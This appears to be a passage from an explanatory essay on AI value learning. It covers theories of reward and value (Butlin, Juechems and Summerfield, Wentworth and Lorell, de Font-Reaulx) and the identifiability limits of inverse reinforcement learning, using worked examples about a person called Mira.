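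### Would a life full of reward be a good life?

Butlin asks which of the ways people value things an AI should aim to learn. They do so through their choices, their desires and beliefs about what is good, the value estimates in their brains (where he places Sotala's account) and their reward functions. An AI could learn any of these. His minimum requirement is that if a person's life scored highly on a measure derived from the chosen target, the life would be good for that person.

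To apply this test, he needs an idea of a good life. He borrows one from objective list theories, which hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. The list includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, and perfectionist goods such as knowledge, achievement, the development of abilities, and excellence in work and play.

A high-reward life does better on this test than one might expect. It would contain plenty of food and little physical suffering. If large social rewards require real friendships and family relationships, it would contain those too, and happiness would presumably follow. Butlin thinks the perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing, since a comfortable and well-loved person might learn and achieve nothing. But psychologists argue that people are motivated to learn, explore, play and reach goals even without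 external rewards. If progress in learning is itself rewarding, a high-reward life would also involve gaining knowledge and developing abilities. Other intrinsic rewards might add achievement and excellence.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Learning medicine and getting better at a well-designed mobile game can both produce the same reward for progress. Virtue is hard to explain in terms of reward, because doing the right thing is sometimes thoroughly unrewarding. The weakest assumption is that large social rewards require real friends. If a convincing imitation of a friend would produce the same reward, a life with only imitation friends would contain as much reward as a life with real ones.

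One of Butlin's own three reasons for pessimism is that direct stimulation of Mira's brain could produce a high-reward life. This follows from Barto's point that animals generate their own reward signals. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* suggests that evolution built internal mechanisms to evaluate even food and drink. Anything that sets off those mechanisms will count as reward, whether or not it is good for the person.

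He also doubts that anyone knows how pleasure and reward are related. If pleasure is reward, then any very pleasant life is a high-reward life, however the pleasure comes about. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several, a very pleasant life might still be low in reward. An AI that measured Mira's pleasure would therefore need to know which theory is correct to work out how rewarding her life was.

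It is also unclear whether people have reward functions. Researchers widely accept that the brain learns values through several systems. If these systems use different reward functions, no single function is Mira's, and something other than reward has to determine how much each function counts. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people learn values and make choices, in which case the AI would be trying to infer a reward function that doesn't exist.

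### The experience machine

Butlin also tests possible targets against a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the John Templeton Foundation's description, a person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their head, and a machine gives them any experience they like. They believe they are living a wonderful life. Nozick used the example to argue against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes. Many philosophers judge that life in the machine would not be good, so Butlin is wary of any target on which such a life would score highly.

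Whether a list of reward sources fails this check depends on how the AI words the entries. The machine can give Mira as much as she wants of "the feeling that her friend is running beside her", but none of "her friend running beside her". Her rewards don't favour the second wording, even though it looks safer. Mira's brain works out how rewarding an event is from what she perceives, and in the machine she would perceive her friend. The reward would be the same, so an AI that had only her rewards to go on would have no reason to prefer the real friend.

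People's reluctance to enter the machine is not conclusive evidence against hedonism, because some may be picturing a power cut or may be attached to the lives they have. But the AI doesn't need to refute hedonism. If Mira understands the offer and refuses it, her refusal reflects what she cares about, and the AI could not have predicted it from her list of reward sources.

### When goals come before rewards

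Perhaps people find things rewarding because they already have goals, rather than the other way around. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield start from the same puzzle as Butlin, which is where an animal's rewards come from if no outside authority supplies them. They doubt that evolution could have fixed them all in advance, because a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous about an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian.

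They extend the set-point formula that Keramati and Gutkin applied to thirst and temperature. They suggest that people form new set points through learning, for things like financial stability, moral worth or professional status. Reward is still a reduction in distance from a set point, but the set points now include the person's goals as well as the body's needs.

Suppose Mira can run 6 kilometres and wants to run 10, and sees her friend for two hours a week and wants five. If a kilometre counts the same as an hour and the gaps combine as a straight-line distance, she is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$ units from her goals. Training that adds a kilometre reduces the distance to $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}$, or about 4.24, so it gives her a reward of about 0.76. If she instead decides that 6 kilometres is far enough, her distance is 3, all from the friendship, and an extra kilometre no longer brings her closer to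 her goals.

If this is how reward works, an AI that lists Mira's sources of reward has recorded a consequence of her goals, and the list will go out of date when she changes her mind. The comparison with thirst fails when she exceeds a goal. According to the formula, once she has settled for 6 kilometres, running a seventh would raise her distance from her goals to about 3.16 and give her a small negative reward, as a fourth glass of water would, but people rarely mind running further than they had hoped.

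Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which people managed a virtual zoo. They chose between offers of lions and elephants, and earned one unit for each animal of the kind they had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Participants gave about equal weight to how many of each animal were on offer and which kind they were short of. Activity in a region at the front of the brain tracked how much each choice restored the balance, independently of the total number of animals. But because the experimenters rewarded balance, the result shows that people can pursue it when it pays, not that they choose careers this way.

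Some taxi drivers go home once they have made a certain amount, even on days when customers are plentiful, which suggests that goals play a central role in how people work out value. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) also supports this view. It discusses an experiment in which people occasionally rated either their feelings about the options or the amounts they expected to win. Those who rated amounts were afterwards less swayed by the context in which they had first encountered an option, so the value people put on something depends partly on what they are attending to. Juechems and Summerfield don't claim that goals explain everything, since people also take an extra bite of dessert when they are full, just because they like it.

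Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) raises a harder problem in *Evidentialism about Reward*. If people acquire new goals by learning, that learning must already have an aim, but the goals were supposed to supply it. Someone could reply that the first goals are innate and that later ones, such as Mira's wish to run 10 kilometres, grow out of them. But that brings back innate rewards, at least as a starting point.

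### Reward as evidence

Reward can be important without being what people are after. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, starts with the example of someone who says they thought they wanted something, but tried it and found it disappointing. This sounds like a person correcting a mistaken belief about their own values, which requires evidence about those values. Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward is that evidence.

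Their example is someone eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. The eater enjoys the taste, which is a positive reward, and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone mentions that they are ant larvae. The eater pictures them squirming, feels disgust and lowers their estimate of how good escamoles are. Another person says that escamoles are very healthy. This produces no reward, but the eater already values health, so they raise the estimate by ordinary reasoning.

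Later, the eater considers that the disgust could have come from their actual values or from a built-in aversion to putting insects in one's mouth. The eater is sure they have the aversion, and it explains the disgust well enough, so the disgust is now weaker evidence about their values. The eater partly reverses the earlier downgrade, though some disgust may remain.

Statisticians call this explaining away. Suppose the eater initially sees a 20% chance that eating larvae really goes against their values and, independently, a 50% chance that they have the built-in aversion. Suppose also that either one always causes disgust, and nothing else does. The chance of disgust is then $1-(0.8\times0.5)=0.6$, so feeling it raises the first probability from 20% to $0.2/0.6$, or about 33%. If the eater then becomes certain of the aversion, that probability returns to 20%. If they became only 90% confident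 of the aversion, it would fall to 28%, so part of the downgrade would remain.

A reader of the post raised the harder case of a sadist who feels good whenever they hurt someone, but avoids doing so because they don't endorse it. The reader thought hurting people might still be one of the sadist's values, outweighed by others. Wentworth and Lorell reply that they had something other than a trade-off in mind. The sadist can see that the good feeling could come from a hardwired response or from really valuing other people's pain. Because the sadist is quite sure of the hardwired response, they should think it less likely that they value the pain.

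The reply works for the sadist, but it seems to apply too widely. Mira's pleasure in a warm room is surely hardwired, and so, probably, is some of her pleasure in company. If a hardwired cause makes pleasure weaker evidence of what she values, the AI should put less weight on the rewards it understands best. Butlin would treat the same innate dispositions as her most fundamental values. Explaining away can remove a reason to think that the sadist values cruelty, but it doesn't settle whether an innate response interferes with a person's values or is part of them.

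The follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, defines a person's values as whatever consistent set of valuations most compactly accounts for the reward signals in their brain. It compares this to watching an invented object on television. Viewers can learn about the object, and even discover a scratch on it, because treating the pictures as views of one object is the shortest way to describe them. If half the screen goes blue, they conclude that the television is faulty, not that the object has turned into a blue square. Similarly, someone who feels a drug rush should conclude that the drug is interfering with the reward signal.

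The same criterion separates a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about those values. Ageing and pregnancy alter a person's rewards over long periods, so separate sets of earlier and later values may describe the signals better than a single set. But a person who expected to enjoy power, and finds they hate stepping on others to get it, may realise that they would always have hated it. In that case, only their beliefs about their values have changed.

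The post concedes that reward signals might not compress well in this way, and then there would be no such thing as a person's values. Commenters questioned the drug case, since some people who take a drug say they love it and mean it. Another commenter brought up the rats that come to like salt when they are short of it. Their rewards reverse, but one could say they valued a stable body throughout. The reply was to choose the shorter description. That rule is clear, but nobody has applied it to a real person's reward signals, and two compact descriptions might differ on the friend, the drug or the salt.

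De Font-Reaulx gives the idea a mathematical form. He supposes that the mind represents a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and tries to achieve it. Reward signals give the mind evidence about basic value, as signals from the retina give it evidence about distance. A person may want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though they have received no new reward. Someone who produces reward artificially gives themselves misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, so a rational person wouldn't choose to do this. This answers the worry about brain stimulation better than anything in the reward function itself.

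The estimates approach basic value over time only if the signals aren't systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a mind whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar, an error that more experience won't correct. An AI that learned this person's reward sources perfectly would repeat the error by putting sugar near the top. It is also unclear how anyone could establish that the basic value was healthy eating and not sweetness. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value is whatever regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and that a man could optimise for holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. This explains what kind of thing to look for, but an AI would still need evidence besides reward to find it.

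### Inferring values from other values

Some of that evidence could come from values the AI already knows. De Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though he has never met the cousin or seen how the cousin behaves around scorpions. He infers this from the cousin's likely concern for staying healthy and unhurt.

His formula has two parts. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

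$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

$r(o)$ is the intrinsic value, and the impact on each outcome $x_i$ is the expected value with $o$ minus the expected value without it. In his example, Miriam is considering a flu vaccine. If we add numbers, she might rate having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believe that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected value is then −2 without the vaccine and −0.5 with it, so the impact is 1.5. If the sore arm has an intrinsic value of −0.5, the vaccine is worth 1 to her. If she believed she was immune, the impact would be 0 and she would skip it.

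Miriam values being vaccinated, but nothing about it rewards her, so it would never appear on a list of her reward sources. An AI could work out that she values it if it knew how she rates flu and sore arms and what she believes about vaccines. In this model, the calculation starts from her reward sources but also requires her beliefs, which the list doesn't include.

De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning confuses reward with value. An algorithm that sees Miriam get the vaccine may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding. It would then be wrong about her psychology and unable to infer that she also wants to avoid flu. Strictly speaking, he says, such methods recover people's preferences, not the reward function that helped produce them.

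The criticism is fair for systems that score each outcome separately. It is less fair for the method in general, because reinforcement learning already distinguishes reward from expected future reward, and an algorithm whose model includes flu could attribute the reward to staying well. Whether it could tell the two explanations apart depends on the evidence. De Font-Reaulx himself says that models of how one outcome leads to another could supply what is missing.

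The scorpion example also makes the task look easier than it is. Almost everyone wants to avoid being stung, so the AI needs to know very little about the person. Mira's job offer brings her friend, her ambition and her promise into conflict, and the formula can't weigh them until the AI knows how much each matters to her.

False beliefs are harder to handle. Suppose someone smokes only because they believe it has a negligible effect on their health. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help them smoke, and leaves the question open. The formula lets the AI calculate what the person would value with accurate beliefs, but someone still has to decide whether the AI should act on that or on what the person values now.

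### Values that come from other people

When a person is fed, warm and safe, bodily rewards often don't favour one choice over another, such as whether Mira should join a choir or a political party. One could argue that people make such choices mainly using ideas they have picked up through language, such as loyalty, success or being a good friend, and that innate drives only loosely constrain these ideas. If so, an AI would learn more about what Mira values from how she and the people around her use the word "loyal" than from measuring her rewards.

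In Orissa, India, temples have zones of increasing purity. Foreigners and dogs may stand near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. Sotala reports a suggestion that children who follow such rules for years may find ideas like sacredness and asceticism natural when they meet them later. They seem to acquire the value through the customs. But adults presumably also approved when the children kept the rules and disapproved when they broke them, so culture may shape values partly through reward. The neuroscience is too unsettled for us to know how much.

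The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that identifying people's values with the rewards and expected rewards they represent would be incomplete, because value also lies in how they divide up the possibilities. Suppose Mira never considers leaving her friend waiting at the corner. An AI might look for the low score she gives to breaking her promise and find none, because breaking it isn't among the options she compares. Her loyalty would show in the options she leaves out. Sotala's suggestion that reward shapes concepts could explain how she came to leave them out, but a list of her rewards would not show that she does.

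*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the broadest criticism, which is that the field mostly treats values as preferences, sometimes openly and sometimes under the name of reward or utility. A preference records that Mira puts one thing above another, but not what she means when she calls something kind or cowardly. There may also be no common scale for comparing some of her values. The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would agree on.

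Sotala shares part of this complaint, since he also rejects bare preferences as a definition of value. He cites a test in which children get the treats on whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, even though they know this will leave them with two. It would be a mistake to conclude that they prefer fewer treats. But Sotala responds by looking for the rewards and feelings that underlie preferences, whereas *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* appeals to what people can justify to one another. A good assistant would keep Mira's secrets even if gossip were one of her greatest pleasures. It would still need to know a good deal about her pleasures to plan her evening well.

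### What the AI should do with the list

The disagreement matters most when what rewards a person conflicts with all the other evidence of what they value. Suppose Mira starts taking a medicine that dulls pleasure, and for two months she finds her evenings with her friend unrewarding. She still turns up, and she says the friendship matters to her.

If reward sources are the target, as in the proposal Butlin assesses, the AI should look for something that still rewards her and let the friendship go. Sotala's account also begins with reward, but it doesn't require this, because her concept of her friend may still carry a good feeling. On Juechems and Summerfield's account, the AI should ask whether the friendship is still one of her goals. Under the 2025 formula, it should ask what else the friendship contributes to. In all three, either reward explains her values or her values explain reward,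 but the AI can't infer her values directly from a list of her reward sources.

If reward is evidence of what a person values, as Wentworth and Lorell think and as de Font-Reaulx argued in 2026, the medicine explains why the reward is missing, so the AI should barely change its estimate of how much the friendship matters. If values come mainly from culture, or if the AI should follow the standards of its role, the two flat months are not very relevant, and the AI should give more weight to what Mira says about her friend and what they have promised each other.

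Treating reward as evidence works best in this case. The AI can learn from Mira's enjoyment without assuming that every change in it reflects a change in her values, and it can weigh her own judgement alongside the rewards. But this only works if the AI knows about the medicine. Otherwise, the same two months would look like good evidence that she had stopped caring about her friend.

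## What can behaviour reveal about reward in principle?

An AI has to find out what rewards Mira before it can weigh those rewards against her other reasons, and the easiest evidence to collect is her behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from that behaviour. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely the limits of what an observer could learn this way, even from an unlimited record of what someone does.

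### How a choice becomes evidence

The usual model divides a life into situations. In a situation $s$ the person takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a new situation $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The observer sees the situations and actions and has to work out $r$. Actions also have later consequences, so the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of wherever it leads:

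$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$V$ is the value function from earlier, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

If the AI assumed that Mira always takes the action with the highest $Q$, one lapse on a tired evening could rule out the correct answer. Most methods therefore assume Boltzmann-rational choice, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

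$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_R(s,a'))}$$

$R$ is a candidate reward function, and $Q_R$ is the value of each action if $R$ is correct. Mira picks at random when $\beta = 0$, and she picks the best option nearly every time when $\beta$ is large.

Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economics and machine learning independently arrived at almost the same formulas, though they explain the randomness in people's choices differently. In the economists' models, Mira always does what is best for her, and her choices look random only because the observer can't see everything she takes into account, such as a sore knee. In machine learning, the randomness is usually part of how she chooses.

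Bayes' rule then tells the AI how to revise its beliefs. The probability of a reward function after some choices is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability it gave to each choice:

$$P(R \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(R) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

Suppose the AI gives even odds to two hypotheses about Mira: either company is worth 1 to her and exertion 0, or exertion is worth 1 and company 0. It sets $\beta$ to 2. On Monday she chooses a run with her friend over staying at home. Under both hypotheses, the run is worth 1 and home is worth 0, so the probability of her choice is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. The odds therefore stay even, no matter how many times she makes the same choice.

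On Tuesday she chooses coffee with her friend over running alone. This choice has a probability of 0.88 under the company hypothesis and 0.12 under the exertion hypothesis. The ratio is $e^2$, so the odds are now about 7.4 to 1 in favour of company. A second choice like it would raise them to about 55 to 1.

These odds compare only the hypotheses the AI has thought of. Perhaps exertion is worth 1 to Mira, but running alone in the dark frightens her, and that fear is worth −2. A run alone on Tuesday evening would then be worth −1 and coffee 0, so she would choose coffee with a probability of 0.88, the same as if she cared only about company. The fear also leaves Monday's prediction unchanged, because her friend was with her. If the AI had started with all three hypotheses equally likely, after Tuesday it would have assigned 47% to company, 47% to exertion with fear, and 6% to exertion without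 fear. Offering the same choice at noon would distinguish the two leading explanations, but the AI would have no reason to expect that choice to be informative unless it had already considered fear of the dark.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Better experiments can separate company from fear, but other ambiguities remain even if the AI observes every choice Mira would make in her present circumstances. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives an exact way to describe these ambiguities. Let $f$ be the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Then $f$ determines the reward function up to a set of transformations $T$ if two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when a transformation in $T$ converts one into the other. Behaviour reveals less about the reward function when $T$ is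 larger.

Rescaling always belongs to this set. If the AI adds 5 to the reward of every option, the extra factor cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. If it doubles every reward and halves $\beta$, the product of reward and $\beta$ stays the same, and so do Mira's choices. Neither change affects which evening she would prefer, so rescaling matters little if the AI only ranks options.

This ambiguity matters more for finding sources of reward. Mira would make the same choices if home were worth 0 to her and the run 1, or if home were worth −1 and the run 0. In the first case the run rewards her, and in the second she is getting away from the house. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay describe the same ambiguity in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

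Potential shaping is harder to spot. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that an agent's best course of action stays the same under any change of this form:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ can assign any number to each situation. Each step adds the potential of the situation it leads to and subtracts the potential of the situation it leaves. Over a whole evening, the potentials in between cancel, leaving only the last potential minus the first.

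Mira's shoes show why this matters. Take $\gamma = 1$, and give a potential of 1 to having her shoes laced and to being outside with them on. Every other situation, including being home for the night, gets 0. A reward function that pays only for the run then turns into one that pays for the laces:

| Step | Reward if the run is the source | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Lacing her shoes | 0 | 1 |
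| Stepping outside | 0 | 0 |
| Running, then going home | 1 | 0 |
| Giving up after lacing | 0 | −1 |

In both columns, the rewards add up to 1 for an evening when Mira runs and 0 for an evening when she gives up. Both reward functions therefore predict the same choices at every point. An AI that watches Mira in one unchanging environment can't tell a source of reward from a means to it, however long it watches.

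Shehab and colleagues give a formula, from earlier work, that covers every reward function behind a given pattern of behaviour. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of each action, $\beta$ is 1, and the rewards don't change over time, it reads:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]$$

$\nu$ can be any function of the situation, and every choice gives a reward function that fits Mira's behaviour perfectly. With $\nu = 0$, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often she takes it, which reproduces her behaviour without explaining it. Running on Monday gets $\log 0.88$, or −0.13, and staying home gets $\log 0.12$, or −2.13.

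### Changing the environment

An AI can reduce the ambiguity by watching Mira when her actions have different consequences. Suppose she knows that as soon as she laces her shoes, her mother will ring and talk for the rest of the evening. If lacing is worth 1 in itself, the probability that she laces her shoes rather than sitting down should be 0.88. If only the run rewards her, the probability should be 0.5, because lacing is worth nothing that evening. The shaped rewards in the table matched her behaviour only because lacing used to lead to a choice between running and giving up.

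Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an observer can recover a person's reward function, up to an added constant, by watching the person act on it in two sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. They assume that the person's choices follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value.

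The algebra shows what "sufficiently different" means. Each environment has its own behaviour, $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$, and its own unknown function, $\nu_1$ or $\nu_2$. Because the reward is the same in both, the two versions of the formula must be equal for every situation and action:

$$\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + \nu_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[\nu_1(s')] = \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + \nu_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[\nu_2(s')]$$

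With $|S|$ situations, there are $2|S|$ unknown numbers. Observing behaviour cannot fix the added constant, so the equations can determine at most $2|S| - 1$ of them. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the observer can recover the reward function up to a constant exactly when the equations reach that limit. If Mira's evening has four situations, the AI needs seven independent equations, which two environments that differ only in the colour of the front door would not supply.

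The choice of environments therefore matters more than their number. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an observer who can choose the environments, much as Meehl's Martian varied the maze until only the sunflower seeds mattered. If the observer can present any environment, a small number is enough to remove this kind of ambiguity. If only some environments are available, an algorithm that always picks the most informative one next comes close to the best result possible for the number of trials.

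For one person, varying the environment looks more practical than varying the discount factor, since the AI can't easily find someone with Mira's rewards but less patience. But the theorems require the reward function to stay the same when the environment changes, and the earlier evidence on response deprivation makes that doubtful. A new environment that gives Mira less of her friend's company may make that company more rewarding. The AI could allow for this by including in each situation how much company she has had lately, but this would add many more situations and unknowns.

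### Rewards and beliefs

The probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ in the equation for $Q$ should be Mira's own estimates, because she acts on what she believes. The AI usually doesn't know these estimates. If she walks to the corner hoping to meet her friend, she may be certain the friend will come and value the meeting at 1, or she may think there is an even chance and value it at 2. The expected reward is 1 in both cases, so the AI can't tell from her walk which is true.

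Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Figuring out what Alice wants* discusses a case in which the goal we infer from an action depends on what we assume the person believes. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want Bob romantically and expect to lose to him.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, try to separate goals from beliefs using a different kind of evidence. A person sees two short sequences of events and says which is better. Many existing methods assume that people add up only the rewards within each sequence. But people also think about what will happen next. A chess player may prefer the clip in which the opponent loses a queen, even if winning is the only thing the player cares about. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a sequence by its rewards plus $V(s_T)$, the future reward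 the person expects from the situation in which it ends:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

They illustrate this with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will like seeing the robot at the left edge. An AI that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes the person knows it too, may conclude that the left edge is rewarding. The new score puts the mistaken belief in $V$ and keeps the goal in $r$.

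The AI can test whether Mira finds lacing her shoes rewarding in itself or only does it as a means to something else. It asks her to compare two ten-minute periods. In the first, she starts on the sofa and ends up standing at the door in laced shoes. In the second, she stands there in laced shoes the whole time. Both end in the same situation, so $V(s_T)$ cancels, whatever she believes about the evening ahead. If lacing has a reward of 1, she should prefer the first with a probability of 0.88. If it is only a means, she should be indifferent.

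The two sequences also have to begin in different situations. Shaping changes a sequence's score only by the potential of its first situation, so it doesn't affect a comparison between sequences that begin in the same one. In ordinary life Mira always chooses from the situation she is already in, so imagined comparisons can reveal shaping that her behaviour in a fixed environment can't.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this approach recovers a reward function that matches the person's long-run preferences, provided one exists and the person judges each sequence by the future they imagine following it. What they imagine can be wrong, but they must expect the effects of any short sequence to fade eventually. They may not expect this of a house fire or a broken friendship.

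In a simulation, two artificial people wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid, and one of them wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same goal from both. But it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Mira would not answer that many questions. Learning was slower when expected future reward dominated the choices, and faster when every sequence ended in the same place. The artificial people chose according to the formula the algorithm assumed, so the experiment tests whether the method can separate goals from beliefs when that formula is right, not whether real people follow it.

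### When the AI doesn't know how Mira plans

All these results assume that the AI knows Mira's planner, the process that turns her reward function and beliefs into behaviour. Her planner was Boltzmann-rational choice with $\beta = 2$. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a planner $p$ as a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, a rule for what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$. To make the AI's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume it knows $\pi$ perfectly, so it can already predict everything Mira will do.

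Their theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. A complete record of Mira's behaviour is therefore compatible with her finding company rewarding, solitude rewarding, or nothing rewarding.

A planner that ignores rewards may seem too artificial to worry about, but a planner that gets everything backwards gives the same trouble. Define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Applying it to the negative of the reward function gives

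$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If company is worth 1 to Mira and $\beta$ is 2, the weight on seeing her friend is $e^{2 \times 1} = e^2$. If company is worth −1 and $\beta$ is −2, the weight is still $e^{(-2)\times(-1)} = e^2$. In the second case Mira dislikes her friend's company and reliably picks what she dislikes, but the AI still gives a probability of 0.88 that she will go on Monday's run. Observing her in a new environment doesn't help the AI tell the two cases apart, because the minus signs cancel there too.

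The AI can't protect itself by choosing a cautious plan either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward an agent misses by not acting in the best way. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Since every reward function fits the evidence, the AI can't rule that function out.

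Preferring shorter programs, as Sezener does, would not be enough to identify Mira's rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann apply that measure of simplicity to the planner and the reward function together, and construct some very short explanations that nobody would accept. In one, Mira has no rewards and her planner does whatever she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she happens to do, and her planner takes the largest immediate reward. Each needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to generate her behaviour, so none can be much shorter.

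Choosing the shortest program still doesn't identify her reward, even if the shortest way to generate her behaviour involves something like a love of company. A program could compute her behaviour from that love and then label the whole computation "planner", leaving the reward empty. The relabelling adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a standard based only on length gives little reason to reject it.

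Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to state how each human bias works. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include such details. They offer this part as a conjecture and note that an explanation's length depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. But the case against simplicity holds without the conjecture, because in any reasonable language the reversed explanation is about as short as the right one. The AI therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Mira wants more of her friend's company or less.

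### Assumptions people already share

People work out what their friends like all the time, so the theorem must leave out something about the problem. Armstrong calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". In his example of Alice at the poker table, it seems easy to tell whether she wants Bob or his money from how she responds when he flirts, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards, but this works only because observers already assume that people confide sincerely in close friends and don't spend their lives pursuing the opposite of what they want. It is logically possible that Alice loves Bob and always acts exactly like someone who loves money, but people dismiss this because they know of no human like that.

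Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake, and an AI can't learn them from observation alone. Armstrong suggests giving the AI the assumptions people already use about each other. For example, people often agree that someone is angry or that drinking has impaired someone's judgement. The AI could then apply these assumptions to anyone, whereas it could infer little about a neighbour's values from learning Mira's.

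In Mira's case, one assumption would be that people rarely dread the friends they seek out every week. If the AI puts the odds against such dread at 99 to 1, it will favour the explanation that she likes her friend by 99 to 1. Observing ten years of evenings won't change those odds, because both explanations assign the same probability to everything she does. The accuracy of this part of the conclusion therefore depends entirely on the assumption.

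A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the assumptions are in people's heads too, so the same theorem would apply to an AI trying to infer them from behaviour. Armstrong agreed that extracting them was no easier than extracting preferences, but he didn't think it was hopeless. The theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. Two algorithms can produce the same outputs but work differently inside, so he proposed looking inside people for the mental models in which they label some outcomes as better than others.

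The commenter found this more promising but saw another difficulty. When Mira imagines how her friend will take some bad news, her brain labels what is good and bad for her friend, and the AI would have to know that these labels don't describe what is good and bad for Mira. The commenter also expected most neuroscientists to doubt that their methods could do this within ten years, and Armstrong granted that he may have been glib in invoking neuroscience.

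It is also unclear how much people's assumptions agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These examples support the claim that a correct planner is complicated, but they also make it less likely that people share enough assumptions to supply one. Most people would agree that Mira isn't at her best after four glasses of wine, but they may well disagree about whether she keeps a promise while exhausted because she values doing so or out of habitual guilt.

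Such disagreements may not always have a correct answer. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong compares asking whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars with asking whether Argentina properly beat England in 1986, after Maradona scored with his hand. The teapot question has an answer even if nobody ever finds it, but the football question depends on what one means by winning. He thinks learning human values is mostly like answering the football question, because the learning procedures define the values they are meant to discover. What rewards Mira may be a factual question, but only once someone has settled which brain signal counts as reward.

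### Learning from people whose rewards are known

An AI could also learn how behaviour relates to reward from cases where it knows both. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, collect examples of behaviour together with the rewards behind it and train a neural network to predict the rewards from the behaviour. They don't specify a planner. The behaviour may be clumsy, mistaken or only a gesture, as long as the examples show what it usually means.

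They tested this on simulated robot arms, using 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. In one test, the robot was supposed to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal, without touching the object. The system inferred a reward function from these gestures, and a robot trained on that function closed about 82% of the distance to the goal on average. A robot trained on the true rewards closed about 90%, and methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

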